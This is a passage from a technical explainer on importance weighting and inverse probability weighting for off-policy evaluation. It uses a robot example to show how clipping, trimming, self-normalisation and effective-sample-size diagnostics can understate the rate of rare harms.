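Economists and epidemiologists face the same difficulty with inverse probability weighting. To estimate the average outcome if everyone were treated, they count each treated person 1/e times, where e, the propensity, is the probability that someone with that person's characteristics gets treatment. A treated person who had a 1% chance of treatment counts 100 times. For the policy "treat everyone", 1/e is the action part of the weight.

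The error of such an estimate ordinarily shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, show that this fails when identification depends on arbitrarily large weights, which happens when some propensities come arbitrarily close to zero. The estimate still converges to the correct answer, but more slowly, at a rate that depends on how the tails of the distributions compare. A study can therefore require an impractical amount of data even when positivity holds for every kind of person.

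How slowly the error shrinks as the sample size n grows depends on how common small propensities are. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, consider populations in which the share of people with a propensity below x shrinks roughly like x^δ as x approaches zero. For example, propensities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have δ = 1. If δ is 1 or more, the errors follow a normal distribution in large samples. If δ is between 0 and 1, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks like n^(−δ/(1+δ)).

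| δ | Error shrinks like | Extra data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |

When the variance is infinite, the errors follow a Lévy stable distribution, which has heavy tails and need not be symmetric. Harm is usually either absent or present, so a few very large weights can only push an estimated harm rate up. As a result, most datasets give a rate that is somewhat too low, while an occasional one gives a rate that is far too high.

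Confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are invalid here, even in large samples. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement to see how much the estimate varies, also fails. Ma and Wang show that subsampling works. It draws much smaller samples without replacement and recomputes the estimate and its standard error on each. Their proof assumes that the pattern of small propensities continues smoothly towards zero and that the distribution of outcomes converges as propensities approach zero. No resampling method can help if the log contains no edge steps, because every resample will also contain none.

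Adding a model of the outcomes doesn't restore normality in general. Heiler and Kazak (2021), in *Valid inference for treatment effect parameters under irregular identification*, derive the same family of limiting distributions for doubly robust estimators, which combine weights with predicted outcomes. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, add that the usual methods can fail even when the researcher knows every propensity exactly, and that the failure can go unnoticed. The robot's largest weight is 20, so its estimates eventually become normal, but at 500 steps the interval still has 39% coverage.

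### Why detailed observations make overlap harder

Many guarantees in causal inference assume strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero and so keeps the weights bounded. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this assumption becomes more restrictive as researchers record more covariates (characteristics such as age or blood pressure).

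Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell treated from untreated people with an accuracy above 1 − η, however many covariates it uses. The KL divergence between the two groups also has a ceiling, which for groups of equal size is

(1 − 2η) log((1 − η)/η).

The divergence is a sum with one term for each covariate, measuring how much information that covariate adds about treatment beyond the earlier ones. The upper bound on this sum stays fixed as covariates are added, so the average term must shrink in proportion to 1/p, where p is the number of covariates. Unless the covariates are strongly correlated, the average difference between the groups' means must also shrink towards zero. Strict overlap can be a severe condition even with one covariate. If that covariate is normally distributed in both groups, the two distributions must be identical.

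Researchers add covariates to make a hidden cause of both treatment and outcome less likely, but adding them can also reduce overlap. Robot developers face the same conflict. Recording whether the floor is wet reveals a hidden source of danger, but it also splits the demonstrations into wet and dry ones, and there may be no examples of wet crossings.

D'Amour and colleagues write about treated and untreated populations, but their argument uses only the bounded ratio between two distributions, so it also applies to d_L and d_D. Weights between 1/20 and 20 correspond to η = 1/21 and a ceiling of 2.7 nats. For a text of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), this ceiling allows an average of 0.0027 nats per token. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation in the Mixtral experiment were several times the ceiling. For a policy that acts on text or camera images,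 a modest cap on the weights therefore requires behaviour almost indistinguishable from the demonstrator's.

However, if treatment depends only on a simple summary of the covariates, overlap in that summary is enough. Suppose a camera image has thousands of pixels but depends only on the robot's position and the lighting, and the lighting is the same for the robot and the demonstrator. The ratio between the two distributions of images then equals the ratio between the two distributions of positions. To use this, developers have to find a summary that leaves out irrelevant detail but keeps everything that affects the ratio. A classifier trained on raw images may instead separate the two sources by an incidental difference, such as the time of day.

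### Ratios that don't multiply over time

The exponential growth with the horizon comes from multiplying a ratio at every step. The stationary ratio avoids this by comparing how often the two policies visit each state over the long run. Multiplying it by the action ratio for the current step gives the weight w from the first example, without using action ratios from other steps. The robot's mean squared weight is therefore 1.373 whether its runs last 20 steps or 20,000. This works in a Markov decision process because the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

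In exchange, developers have to estimate the state part of the ratio, which brings all the difficulties of the DICE methods. The ratio also still requires overlap, so missing support remains just as much of a problem.

This benefit also depends on different trajectories reaching the same states. A language model's state is all the text so far, and two conversations rarely share a state after their first few sentences. The ratio between the probabilities of reaching a given text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the state ratio still contains the growing product that the method was meant to remove. A shorter summary of the conversation would avoid this only if it kept everything that affects what happens next.

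### Which rates survive when the ratio has no limit

Earlier theory for stationary ratios mostly assumed a fixed upper limit on them. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, drop this assumption. They start from a doubly robust estimator, which for discounted rewards is

(1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] + average over the log of w × [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)].

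Here r is the logged reward and s′ is the next state. Q(s, a) is the predicted discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its average over the learned policy's choices. The first part predicts the result from the starting states, and the second corrects that prediction using its errors on the logged data. If either the predictions or the weights are exactly right, the estimate is correct on average. Large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards, which helps most where predictions are good. Predictions are likely to be poor near the edge of the data, where there are few examples to learn from.

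Mehrabi and Wager cap the state part of the weight at a level that rises with the length of the log, T. Their condition on overlap is that, under the policy that collected the data, the probability of a state ratio above x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+δ)). The mean squared error then behaves as follows:

| Tail of the state ratio | Mean squared error shrinks like |
|---|---|
| δ above 1 | 1/T |
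| δ equal to 1 | (log T)/T |
| δ between 0 and 1 | T^(−2δ/(1+δ)) |

Taking square roots gives the same exponents as in Ma and Wang's results. An unbounded ratio therefore doesn't by itself make an estimate unreliable. If the squared ratio has a finite average, the estimate still converges at the ordinary rate. If δ is also above 1 and slightly stronger conditions hold, normal confidence intervals remain valid.

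Suppose the old policy keeps a simple queue at 50% of its capacity, so that the probability of n people waiting or being served is proportional to 0.5^n. If a new policy raises the load to 60%, the ratio of new to old probabilities grows without limit as n increases, but the average of its square is still finite. At 80% load that average is infinite, δ is about 0.47, and cutting the error tenfold takes nearly 1,300 times as much data instead of 100.

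These rates hold only if the policy that collected the data is known and stochastic, the ratio of action probabilities is bounded, and the influence of the system's past fades over time. The estimates of Q and the state ratio must also be accurate enough that the product of their errors doesn't dominate.

For long-run averages, Mehrabi and Wager show that some overlap is guaranteed when the influence of the starting state fades quickly. If no action is more than e^ζ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, and that influence fades by a factor of e every t₀ steps, then δ is at least 1/(ζt₀). For a policy that makes no action more than 1.2 times as likely, error shrinks at the ordinary rate if t₀ is 5. If t₀ is 20, the guaranteed δ drops to 0.27, and a tenfold cut in error can take about 44,000 times as much data. No estimator can improve on these rates across all systems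 that satisfy the conditions, apart from a logarithmic factor at δ = 1. The long-run average is also a poor measure of the risk of permanent accidents. A robot with any steady chance of going over the edge for good eventually will, so its long-run average can't distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one.

Mehrabi and Wager compared the capped and uncapped estimators in simulations, giving both the exact state ratio so that errors in estimating it could not affect the results. One system had 20 states, and the ratio in the last state was 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion. This ratio was bounded, so the older theory applied, but the capped estimator had a much smaller mean squared error on logs of 500 to 62,500 steps. Its error was also smaller on a queue with an unbounded ratio. In a third comparison, the uncapped estimator's bias and variance both became much worse as the new policy pushed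 the queue into states that the old policy rarely reached.

The rewards in these simulations make capping look safer than it would be for rare harms. Apart from a little noise, they were between 5 and 10 in every state, so giving too little weight to unfamiliar states reduced accuracy only slightly. The robot's harm is zero everywhere except at the edge, where a cap would reduce the weight.

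## What do clipping and trimming fix, and what do they hide?

Huge weights make these estimates unstable. The standard remedies are to cap the weights, rescale them, drop the data that carry them, or penalise policies that require them during training. Each remedy can reduce variance, but it also introduces bias or changes what is being estimated. For the robot, most of that change occurs at the dangerous edge.

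### Clipping

Clipping replaces each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap M. From n independent steps, the estimate becomes

(1/n) Σ min(w_i, M) h_i.

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, gives its bias as

−Σ h (d_L − M d_D), summed over the places where w exceeds M,

and shows that its variance is at most M Σ d_L h²/n. Lowering the cap therefore reduces the variance and increases the bias. In the extreme case of a cap of zero, as *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) points out, the estimate is always zero.

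With a cap of 5, the expected estimate of the robot's edge rate is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 instead of 0.02. The standard deviation at 500 steps falls from 0.028 to 0.007. The root mean squared error, the usual standard, combines bias and variance, and it falls from 0.028 to 0.017. It is a poor standard for rare harms, because a method that ignores the data and always returns zero has an error of 0.02, which is also lower than the unclipped estimate's. The cap with the smallest error here is about 6.7, and its expected estimate is a third of the true rate.

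Ionides raises the cap with the sample size n so that the bias eventually disappears. If the data cover everything the learned policy does, the estimate converges for any cap that grows without limit but more slowly than n. The best rate depends on how common large weights are. Suppose the chance of a weight above x falls like x^(−(1+α)). For α below 1, a cap proportional to n^(1/(1+α)) gives a mean squared error that shrinks like n^(−2α/(1+α)), the same exponent that Mehrabi and Wager found for long logs. Heavier tails call for a higher cap because clipping them removes more of the quantity being estimated. Since α is rarely known, Ionides recommends a cap of √n. With this cap, the estimate always converges, and its errors are normally distributed in large samples when h is bounded. In tests that included a model of cholera epidemics, it did nearly as well as the best fixed cap.

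For the robot, the clipping threshold √n is 5 at 25 steps and reaches 20 at 400 steps. Beyond that it clips nothing, so at 500 steps the estimate is as unstable as it was without clipping. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) derives a threshold that also depends on the desired confidence and on a divergence between the two distributions, but that divergence is hard to measure where data are scarce.

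Ionides expects the largest weights to coincide with small values of h when the sampling distribution is reasonable, but at the edge the largest weight belongs to the only place where h isn't zero. Ionides also treats a marked difference between the clipped and unclipped estimates as a reason to look for better data. That check fails in the 61% of 500-step logs that contain no edge step, because both estimates are zero. Ionides's method for choosing a cap from the data has the same weakness, since it estimates the bias from the same log.

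### Cautious about reward, optimistic about harm

The direction of the bias follows from one line. For any h that is never negative,

Σ d_D min(w, M) h ≤ Σ d_L h,

because min(w, M) is never larger than w. Missing support pushes the same way, since places without data contribute nothing to the left side. If h is a reward, the estimate errs towards caution. If h is a harm, it errs towards optimism, and it errs most where the learned policy departs furthest from the demonstrator.

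The result therefore depends on whether developers record steps at the edge as a missing reward or as a cost. The weights away from the edge are 0.945 and 1.3, so a cap of 5 doesn't change them. If developers give the robot a reward of 1 for every step away from the edge and 0 at the edge, the expected reward is 0.98, which implies an edge rate of 0.02. If they instead record a cost of 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere, the same cap gives an edge rate of 0.005.

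This suggests a repair, which is to estimate the safe share and subtract it from one:

edge rate ≈ 1 − (1/n) Σ min(w_i, M)(1 − h_i).

With exact weights, the expected estimate is 0.02, and its standard deviation at 500 steps is only about 0.005. The repair works even if the demonstrator never visits the edge. The log then contains no information about the edge, but the exact weights for the other regions show that the learned policy spends 98% of its time in them, so it must spend the remaining 2% elsewhere. The method counts all of that 2% as unsafe. If some of it is harmless, the estimate is too high, which is the preferable error for a safety check.

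*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the Bing search engine, uses the same accounting to build an interval. It drops every sample whose weight exceeds a limit and averages the rest. If the quantity of interest lies between 0 and B, the dropped part can add at most B × (1 − average retained weight). In the robot example, with a limit of 5, the average harm in the retained data is 0 and the average retained weight is 0.98, so the edge rate lies between 0 and 0.02, before allowing for sampling error.

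The study separates uncertainty caused by unexplored conditions from uncertainty caused by a small sample. More data of the same kind reduces only the sampling uncertainty, so the distinction helps developers decide whether to record for longer or under different conditions. The researchers randomised a threshold for displaying advertisements on 22 million results pages, then used the logs to estimate the effect of lowering it by about 18%. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages that used the lower threshold. The uncertainty from unexplored conditions grew sharply for hypothetical thresholds outside the randomised range.

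### Self-normalisation, and why the repair often fails

The Bing engineers could calculate their weights because they had designed the randomisation themselves. Analysts who know the weights only up to an unknown constant usually divide by their sum:

Σ w_i h_i / Σ w_i.

This method, called self-normalisation, cancels the unknown constant and keeps the estimate within the range of the logged values of h. Clipping still works with unscaled weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes the version of Ionides's cap for them, which is √n times their average. If the data cover everything the learned policy does, the bias from dividing shrinks as the sample grows. Self-normalisation changes little for the robot at 500 steps, where the expected edge rate is 0.019 and the standard deviation is 0.027.

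The repair fails, however, if the weights are self-normalised, because dividing by their sum makes them average exactly 1. One minus the safe share then equals the direct estimate of harm, and both are zero if the log contains no edge steps. Without normalisation, the weights average 0.98 when the demonstrator never visits the edge, and the missing 0.02 is the only sign that the learned policy visits states absent from the data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* warns that dividing by the sum gives erroneous results when the data cover some regions poorly.

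| Method, 500 independent steps | Expected edge rate | Standard deviation | Expected rate if the demonstrator never visits the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Cap of 5 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0 |
| One minus safe share, exact weights | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Estimated weights cause a similar problem. If a classifier's weights are 1% too high away from the edge, the safe share becomes 0.990 and the edge rate falls to 0.010. If they are 2% too high, the edge rate falls to 0.0004. Errors of this size are small for a density ratio, and nothing in the log would reveal them. Developers often rescale a learned ratio so that it averages 1 over the log, which has the same effect as self-normalising.

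Exact weights are realistic mainly for whole runs, because calculating them takes only the two policies' action probabilities. Software can record those probabilities as it acts, but a human demonstrator can't. Having exact weights can help a lot. If each of 20 steps is an independent draw from the robot's three regions, the learned policy reaches the edge in about 33% of runs. With 500 demonstration runs, a direct estimate of that figure has a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with 0.016 for an estimate made by subtracting the share of safe runs from one.

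### Turning capped weights into a guarantee

A downward bias is useful for setting a lower limit. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses it to limit how badly a new policy might perform before anyone runs it. The paper rescales each run's total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the run's weight to get X. The average of X is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected rescaled reward, but a standard confidence limit depends on the largest value X could take. In the paper's simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, that value was about 2.5 billion, although the largest X in 100,000 runs was about 316.

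They therefore replace X with Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower the average, so any valid lower limit for the average of Y is also valid for the average of X. With one cap c for all runs, the true expected return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are the sample mean and variance of Y. The limit now depends on the chosen cap instead of the largest possible weight. The proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the runs and calculate the limit from the rest. On the hill task, the average weighted return was 0.191, and the 95% lower limits were:

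| Method | Lower limit on return |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding, which uses the full range | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped weighted returns | 0.154 |

Thomas and colleagues also prove that the lower limit holds when support is missing. Returns are never negative, so leaving out unlogged behaviour cannot raise the expected estimate. They tested the method on a simulator of a large company's website, where the old advertising policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged runs, the 95% lower limit for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a follow-up by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, builds such guarantees into a learning algorithm, so that the chance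 of returning a policy below a chosen performance level is at most δ.

Developers need an upper limit on harm, and capping the harm itself can't provide one. A direct upper limit has to use the largest possible weight, which developers can't learn from a log with no edge steps. Even if they knew that weight was 20, the uncapped formula would give a 95% upper limit of 0.345 from 500 steps with no visits to the edge.

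Developers can get a better upper limit on the unsafe share by giving each safe step a return of 1 and each unsafe step a return of 0, finding the lower limit on the safe share, and subtracting it from one. With exact weights and a cap of 1.3, the upper limit on the robot's edge rate would typically be about 0.056 at 500 steps and 0.026 at 5,000. The same method works for whole runs if each run that never enters the unsafe region gets a return of 1 and every other run gets 0. If harm varies in severity, developers also need to know the maximum harm, because they must assume the worst case for the missing probability.

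This guarantee is additive, so it needs a lot of data when harms are very rare. Ordinary differences between the robot's weights on the open path and in the passage add noise that doesn't shrink as the harm becomes rarer. Reducing the margin of error to one in a million would take about 90 billion independent steps. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the data requirements of such limits as prohibitive in fields like robotics, where logs are small.

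*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) extends weighted guarantees to the whole distribution of outcomes, not just their average. It needs no upper limit on the weights, but it requires them to average exactly 1 under the process that generated the log. Missing support violates that condition, as in the example, where the weights average 0.98.

### Learning from logs with a variance penalty

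The asymmetry becomes more serious when developers use the estimate to choose a policy. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, study systems that learn from records of past choices, such as which advertisements a website showed and whether people clicked. Minimising the weighted loss directly favours policies whose losses look low only because the estimate is noisy. They add a penalty and choose the policy that minimises

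clipped estimate of loss + λ √(variance/n),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance is that of the clipped, weighted losses for the policy under consideration. This objective follows the form of an upper limit on the true loss, so it selects the policy with the best guarantee that the log can support, which may not be the best policy. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing the penalty takes a pass over the entire dataset, which scales poorly.

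The method fails if the loss is positive. A policy that never takes any logged action gives every logged step a weight of zero, so its estimated loss and variance are both zero, the best possible score. Training would then favor policies that avoid the logged actions. Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by subtracting the largest possible loss and rescaling, so that every loss lies between −1 and 0. An action without data then contributes 0, the worst value. For the robot, the loss at the edge changes from 1 to 0 and the loss everywhere else changes from 0 to −1, so training uses the estimated share of safe steps instead of the harm estimate.

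If λ is too large, the problem returns, because a policy that avoids the logged data also removes the variance. Another defence is self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) describes it as a response to "propensity overfitting", in which training lowers the estimated loss by changing how much weight falls on the logged data. Self-normalisation prevents a policy from gaining just by making all the weights small, but it also hides how much of the policy's behaviour is missing from the log.

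### Trimming and overlap weights change the question

Clipping gives a biased estimate of the original quantity, while trimming changes the quantity being estimated because it drops people or steps with poor overlap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this distinction "extremely important" in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* and advise researchers to choose a method based on the question they want to answer.

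In a medical study, let e(x) be the propensity for treatment of people with characteristics x. A general target is

average of t(x) × effect(x), divided by the average of t(x),

where effect(x) is the treatment's effect on people with those characteristics and t(x) sets how much they count. Setting t(x) to 1 gives the effect in the whole population. Trimming sets it to 1 if e(x) lies between a and 1 − a, and to 0 otherwise. Crump and colleagues derived the cutoff that minimises the variance of the estimate, and, as Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, report, they found that a = 0.1 is usually close to it. Many researchers therefore keep only people with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

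Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky's overlap weights replace the sharp cutoff with t(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)). A treated person gets a weight of 1 − e(x) and an untreated person gets e(x), so no weight exceeds 1. People whose chance of treatment is close to one half count most. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, this choice of t(x) gives the estimate the smallest large-sample variance of any.

Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, compared these methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people, with effects that differed between people. They scored each method against its own target. With poor overlap and a correct propensity model, the results were:

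| Method | True effect in its target population | Relative bias | Root mean squared error | 95% interval contains its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse weights | 1.17 | 9.2% | 0.53 | 74% |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | 1.39 | 0.6% | 0.087 | 94% |
| Overlap weights | 1.38 | 0.3% | 0.063 | 95% |

Trimming and overlap weights are far more accurate than the full weights, but their targets are about 18% larger than the effect in the whole population. If the overlap estimate were used for the whole population, its error would be about 0.22. That is still smaller than the full weights' error of 0.53, but more data would reduce only the full weights' error. The overlap estimate would converge to 1.38, and its confidence interval would narrow around that value instead of the whole-population effect.

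Precision also makes a wrong model more misleading. When Zhou and colleagues left a squared variable out of the propensity model, overlap weights still had a much smaller error (0.17) than full weights (0.71). But the 95% intervals from overlap weights contained the target only 33% of the time, compared with 92% for the much wider intervals from full weights.

Trimming doesn't always reduce variance. Zhou and colleagues examined smoking during pregnancy and birth weight among 157,988 first-time Black mothers in North Carolina. Most had a low probability of smoking, so trimming at a cutoff of 0.1 removed 82.6% of them. The estimated effect on birth weight changed from −118 grams to −154 grams, and the standard error rose from 7.2 to 10.6. Overlap weights gave −130 grams with a standard error of 6.4. These estimates can differ without any of them being wrong, because they concern different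 groups of mothers.

The overlap population also depends on how treatment was assigned in the past. In a simulation in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou, 2022), the average effect in the whole population was 54.75. In the overlap population, it was 69.87 when 17% of people got the treatment and 38.79 when 83% did, although the treatment had the same effect on each kind of person in both cases.

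To apply these methods to the robot, developers could pool equal numbers of demonstration steps and learned-policy steps and define e as the probability that a step came from the learned policy. Then e = w/(1 + w), which is 0.49 on the open path, 0.57 in the passage and 0.95 at the edge. The 0.1–0.9 rule keeps only steps with weights between 1/9 and 9, so it removes only the edge steps, and the estimated edge rate becomes zero whatever the policy does. Overlap weights describe a population that spends about 0.19% of its time at the edge, compared with 2% for the learned policy. The 0.19% would also be zero if the demonstrator never went there.

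Doctors have good reasons to want such an answer. Matsouaka and Zhou argue that an estimate has little clinical meaning if it includes patients with a clear reason to receive or avoid a treatment, because the choice for them is already settled. Their example is the effect of breastfeeding on babies whose mothers can't breastfeed. The estimate matters for patients whose doctors are uncertain about the treatment, and overlap weights emphasize those patients. Robot developers have similar questions, such as which of two controllers moves more smoothly through places that both often visit.

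A safety guarantee has to cover everything the learned policy will do. A doctor can withhold a drug from the kinds of patients a study excluded. But if an analyst trims the edge from the data, the robot will still reach it on one step in fifty unless something physically keeps it away.

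## Can effective sample size show when an estimate should not be trusted?

Before relying on a reweighted estimate, analysts usually check one number, the effective sample size (ESS). If 500 recorded steps have an ESS of 50, the estimate should be about as accurate as one from 50 steps of running the learned policy itself. The usual formula needs only the weights:

ESS = (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i².

It equals n when all n weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight makes up nearly the whole sum.

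### Where the formula comes from

Augustine Kong sketched the derivation in a 1992 technical report. Elvira, Martino and Robert gave the full derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), including final steps for which they could find no published source.

Let H be the true average of h under the learned policy, and V the variance of h under that policy. Running the policy for n steps estimates H with variance V/n. Reweighting n demonstration steps with self-normalised weights has a large-sample variance of about

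(1/n) Σ d_L w (h − H)².

ESS is n times the variance from direct running, divided by the variance from reweighting. To remove h from the answer, the derivation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages:

Σ d_L w (h − H)² ≈ (Σ d_L w) × V.

V then cancels. Since Σ d_L w equals Σ d_D w², which is 1 plus the variance of the weights,

ESS ≈ n/(1 + CV²).

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Estimating both from the sample gives the formula at the start. The robot's mean squared weight is 1.373, so its ESS is 73% of the sample, or 364 of 500 steps.

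This derivation relies on several approximations. The variance formula ignores the bias of self-normalised estimates, which can be large in small samples. The derivation assumes independent steps from a single source, but consecutive robot steps resemble each other. It also assumes correctly scaled weights, but analysts apply the result to weights they know only up to a constant factor. The riskiest approximation is splitting the product, which works only if large weights don't coincide with unusual outcomes. Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that they couldn't guarantee the omitted term was small, but they liked the result because it doesn't involve h.

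### One number for every question

For a rare harm, large weights and unusual outcomes do coincide. Keeping the product intact gives a separate ESS for each quantity that developers might want to estimate from the robot's 500 steps:

| Quantity | Usual formula | With the product kept intact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the narrow passage | 364 | 381 |
| Share of time at the dangerous edge | 364 | 25 |

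The usual formula is nearly right for the passage and about 14 times too high for the edge.

A low ESS doesn't prove that an estimate is bad, because a log can be much better than its ESS suggests. Suppose a simulator log spends half its steps at the edge, 45% on open path and 5% in the passage. Its ESS is 257 out of 500, lower than for the demonstrations, but it estimates the edge rate about as accurately as 6,300 steps of running the robot would. The usual formula can't show this because it never exceeds n. It also never falls below 1, so it can't reveal an infinite variance. In simulations with bell curves, Elvira and colleagues found that the formula overstated accuracy when the data were centred in the wrong place and could understate it when the data were spread more widely than the target.

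Even an exact ESS only compares reweighting with running the policy directly. If the robot matched the demonstrator perfectly, every weight would be 1 and the ESS would be 500 out of 500. An event that happens once in a thousand steps would still be absent from 61% of 500-step logs.

Elvira and colleagues suggest including the outcome h in the ESS by replacing each weight w with |h|w. For the edge rate, this product is the same for every edge step and zero elsewhere, so the adjusted ESS is the number of edge steps in the log. If there are no edge steps, it is zero divided by zero, so the developers can at least tell that they have nothing to average.

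### The best reading comes from the worst sample

Developers have to estimate the ESS from the weights in their log, because they don't know its true value of 73%. Their estimate depends almost entirely on how many edge steps they happened to record. The table uses typical numbers of path and passage steps.

| Edge steps among 500 | Probability | Calculated ESS | Self-normalised edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
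| 0 | 61% | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 59% | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8% | 43% | 0.076 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 36% | 0.110 |

Most likely, the log contains no edge steps, the estimated harm is zero and the ESS is close to 100%. Recording one edge step gives the developers their first evidence of danger but lowers the ESS by 40 percentage points. A team that used ESS to choose among logs would therefore prefer those without edge steps. If the demonstrator never visits the edge, the ESS is 99% no matter how long the log is.

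The gap is larger for whole runs. With 500 runs of 20 independent steps, the mean squared weight of 564 implies an ESS of about 0.9. Nine out of ten datasets contain no run with two edge steps, and in those the calculated ESS is typically around 80.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the problem. If the data distribution enters the unsafe region with probability q, the estimate from n samples is zero with probability (1 − q)^n. For the estimate to settle near the true rate, n must therefore be large compared with 1/q, which is 1,000 for the robot. The paper's main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this convergence. When a step is drawn from the learned policy's behaviour inside the unsafe region, its weight divided by the true harm rate must almost always be small compared with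 n. At the edge, this ratio is 20/0.02, which is also 1,000.

Beh and colleagues also show why demonstrations are a poor source for this purpose. Engineers who simulate rare failures choose a sampling distribution that makes failures more common, whereas a careful demonstrator makes them less common. When q is far below the true harm rate p, a sample size such as 1/√(pq) is large enough for direct running but too small for reweighting. For the robot, this is about 224 steps. In that many steps, the robot would fail to reach the edge only 1% of the time, while a demonstration log of the same length would contain no visit to the edge 80% of the time. This comparison covers accuracy but not safety, since running the robot means visiting the edge.

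### The largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the fault affects more than one formula. A check on the estimated variance fails because the variance is itself a reweighted average, so it is unreliable in the same samples as the original estimate. They expect estimates of the KL divergence to fail in the same way. ESS also relies on a reweighted average, because the mean squared weight over the demonstrations is a reweighted estimate of the learned policy's average weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that self-normalised checks share the problem but have no proof.

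Their alternative is the largest weight's share of the total:

Q = max w_i/Σ w_i.

They average Q over repeated samples of the same size and accept that size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In their version of the 100 junctions, the estimated standard deviation looked small too early, but averaging Q over 500 repetitions at each sample size correctly showed that the estimate had not settled.

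For the robot, Q is about 0.003 in a 500-step log with no edge steps and 0.039 in a log with one. The average over many such logs is about 0.017, so the full procedure correctly rejects 500 steps. But developers with one log have only one value of Q, which passes easily in 61% of cases. Ten new logs would include at least one edge step 99% of the time, but a team that could record ten logs should pool them and estimate the edge rate from all 5,000 steps. The procedure suits simulations, where new samples are easy to generate.

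Chatterjee and Diaconis give their own counterexample. The data are sampled uniformly from N places, while the target distribution puts just over half its probability on one of them and divides the rest equally. With a million places and 1,000 samples, 99.9% of datasets contain no sample from that one place. In those datasets, every weight is 0.5, so Q is 0.001 and the sample passes, although the estimate leaves out half of the target distribution.

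### The tail index

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* measures how quickly large weights become rare. If the chance of a weight above x falls like x^(−1/k), then k is the tail index, and a larger k means a heavier tail. The weights have a finite variance only if k is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if k is below 1.

The method takes the largest n/5 or 3√n of the n weights, whichever is fewer, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. The shape of the fitted curve gives an estimate of k. The method then replaces the largest weights with the values the curve predicts, which causes less bias than capping them all at one level. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* recommends a warning when k exceeds 0.7. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) reports that a later version of the rule lowers the threshold for small samples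 to 1 − 1/log₁₀(n). This threshold is 0.63 for 500 steps and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200.

The index works well when moderately large weights are a sign of larger ones. In the queue example, moving from 50% to 60% of capacity gives a k of 0.26, which is safe. Moving to 80% gives a k of 0.68, which is above the threshold for 500 observations but below it for 5,000, even though cutting the error tenfold can still take nearly 1,300 times as much data.

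The robot's weights jump from 1.3 to 20 with no values in between, so in a log without edge steps, the 67 largest weights are all 1.3 or lower. More data would not produce a warning about the tail, because the index k describes the limit of ever-larger weights, and the robot's weights stop at 20. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) defines k by which powers of the weight have a finite average. By that definition, the robot's true k is zero, the best possible value for a check that only tests whether those averages are finite.

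*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also recommends calculating the index for the outcome of interest, h. When h can be zero, it uses √(1 + h²) × w. If the log has no edge steps, h is always zero and this expression reduces to the ordinary weights, w.

### Tests for overlap

Causal inference has tests that look for poor overlap directly. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, warn that the common practice of inspecting a plot of estimated propensities can mislead. They study the overlap slack,

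O* = the smallest value of min(e(x), 1 − e(x)) over all x,

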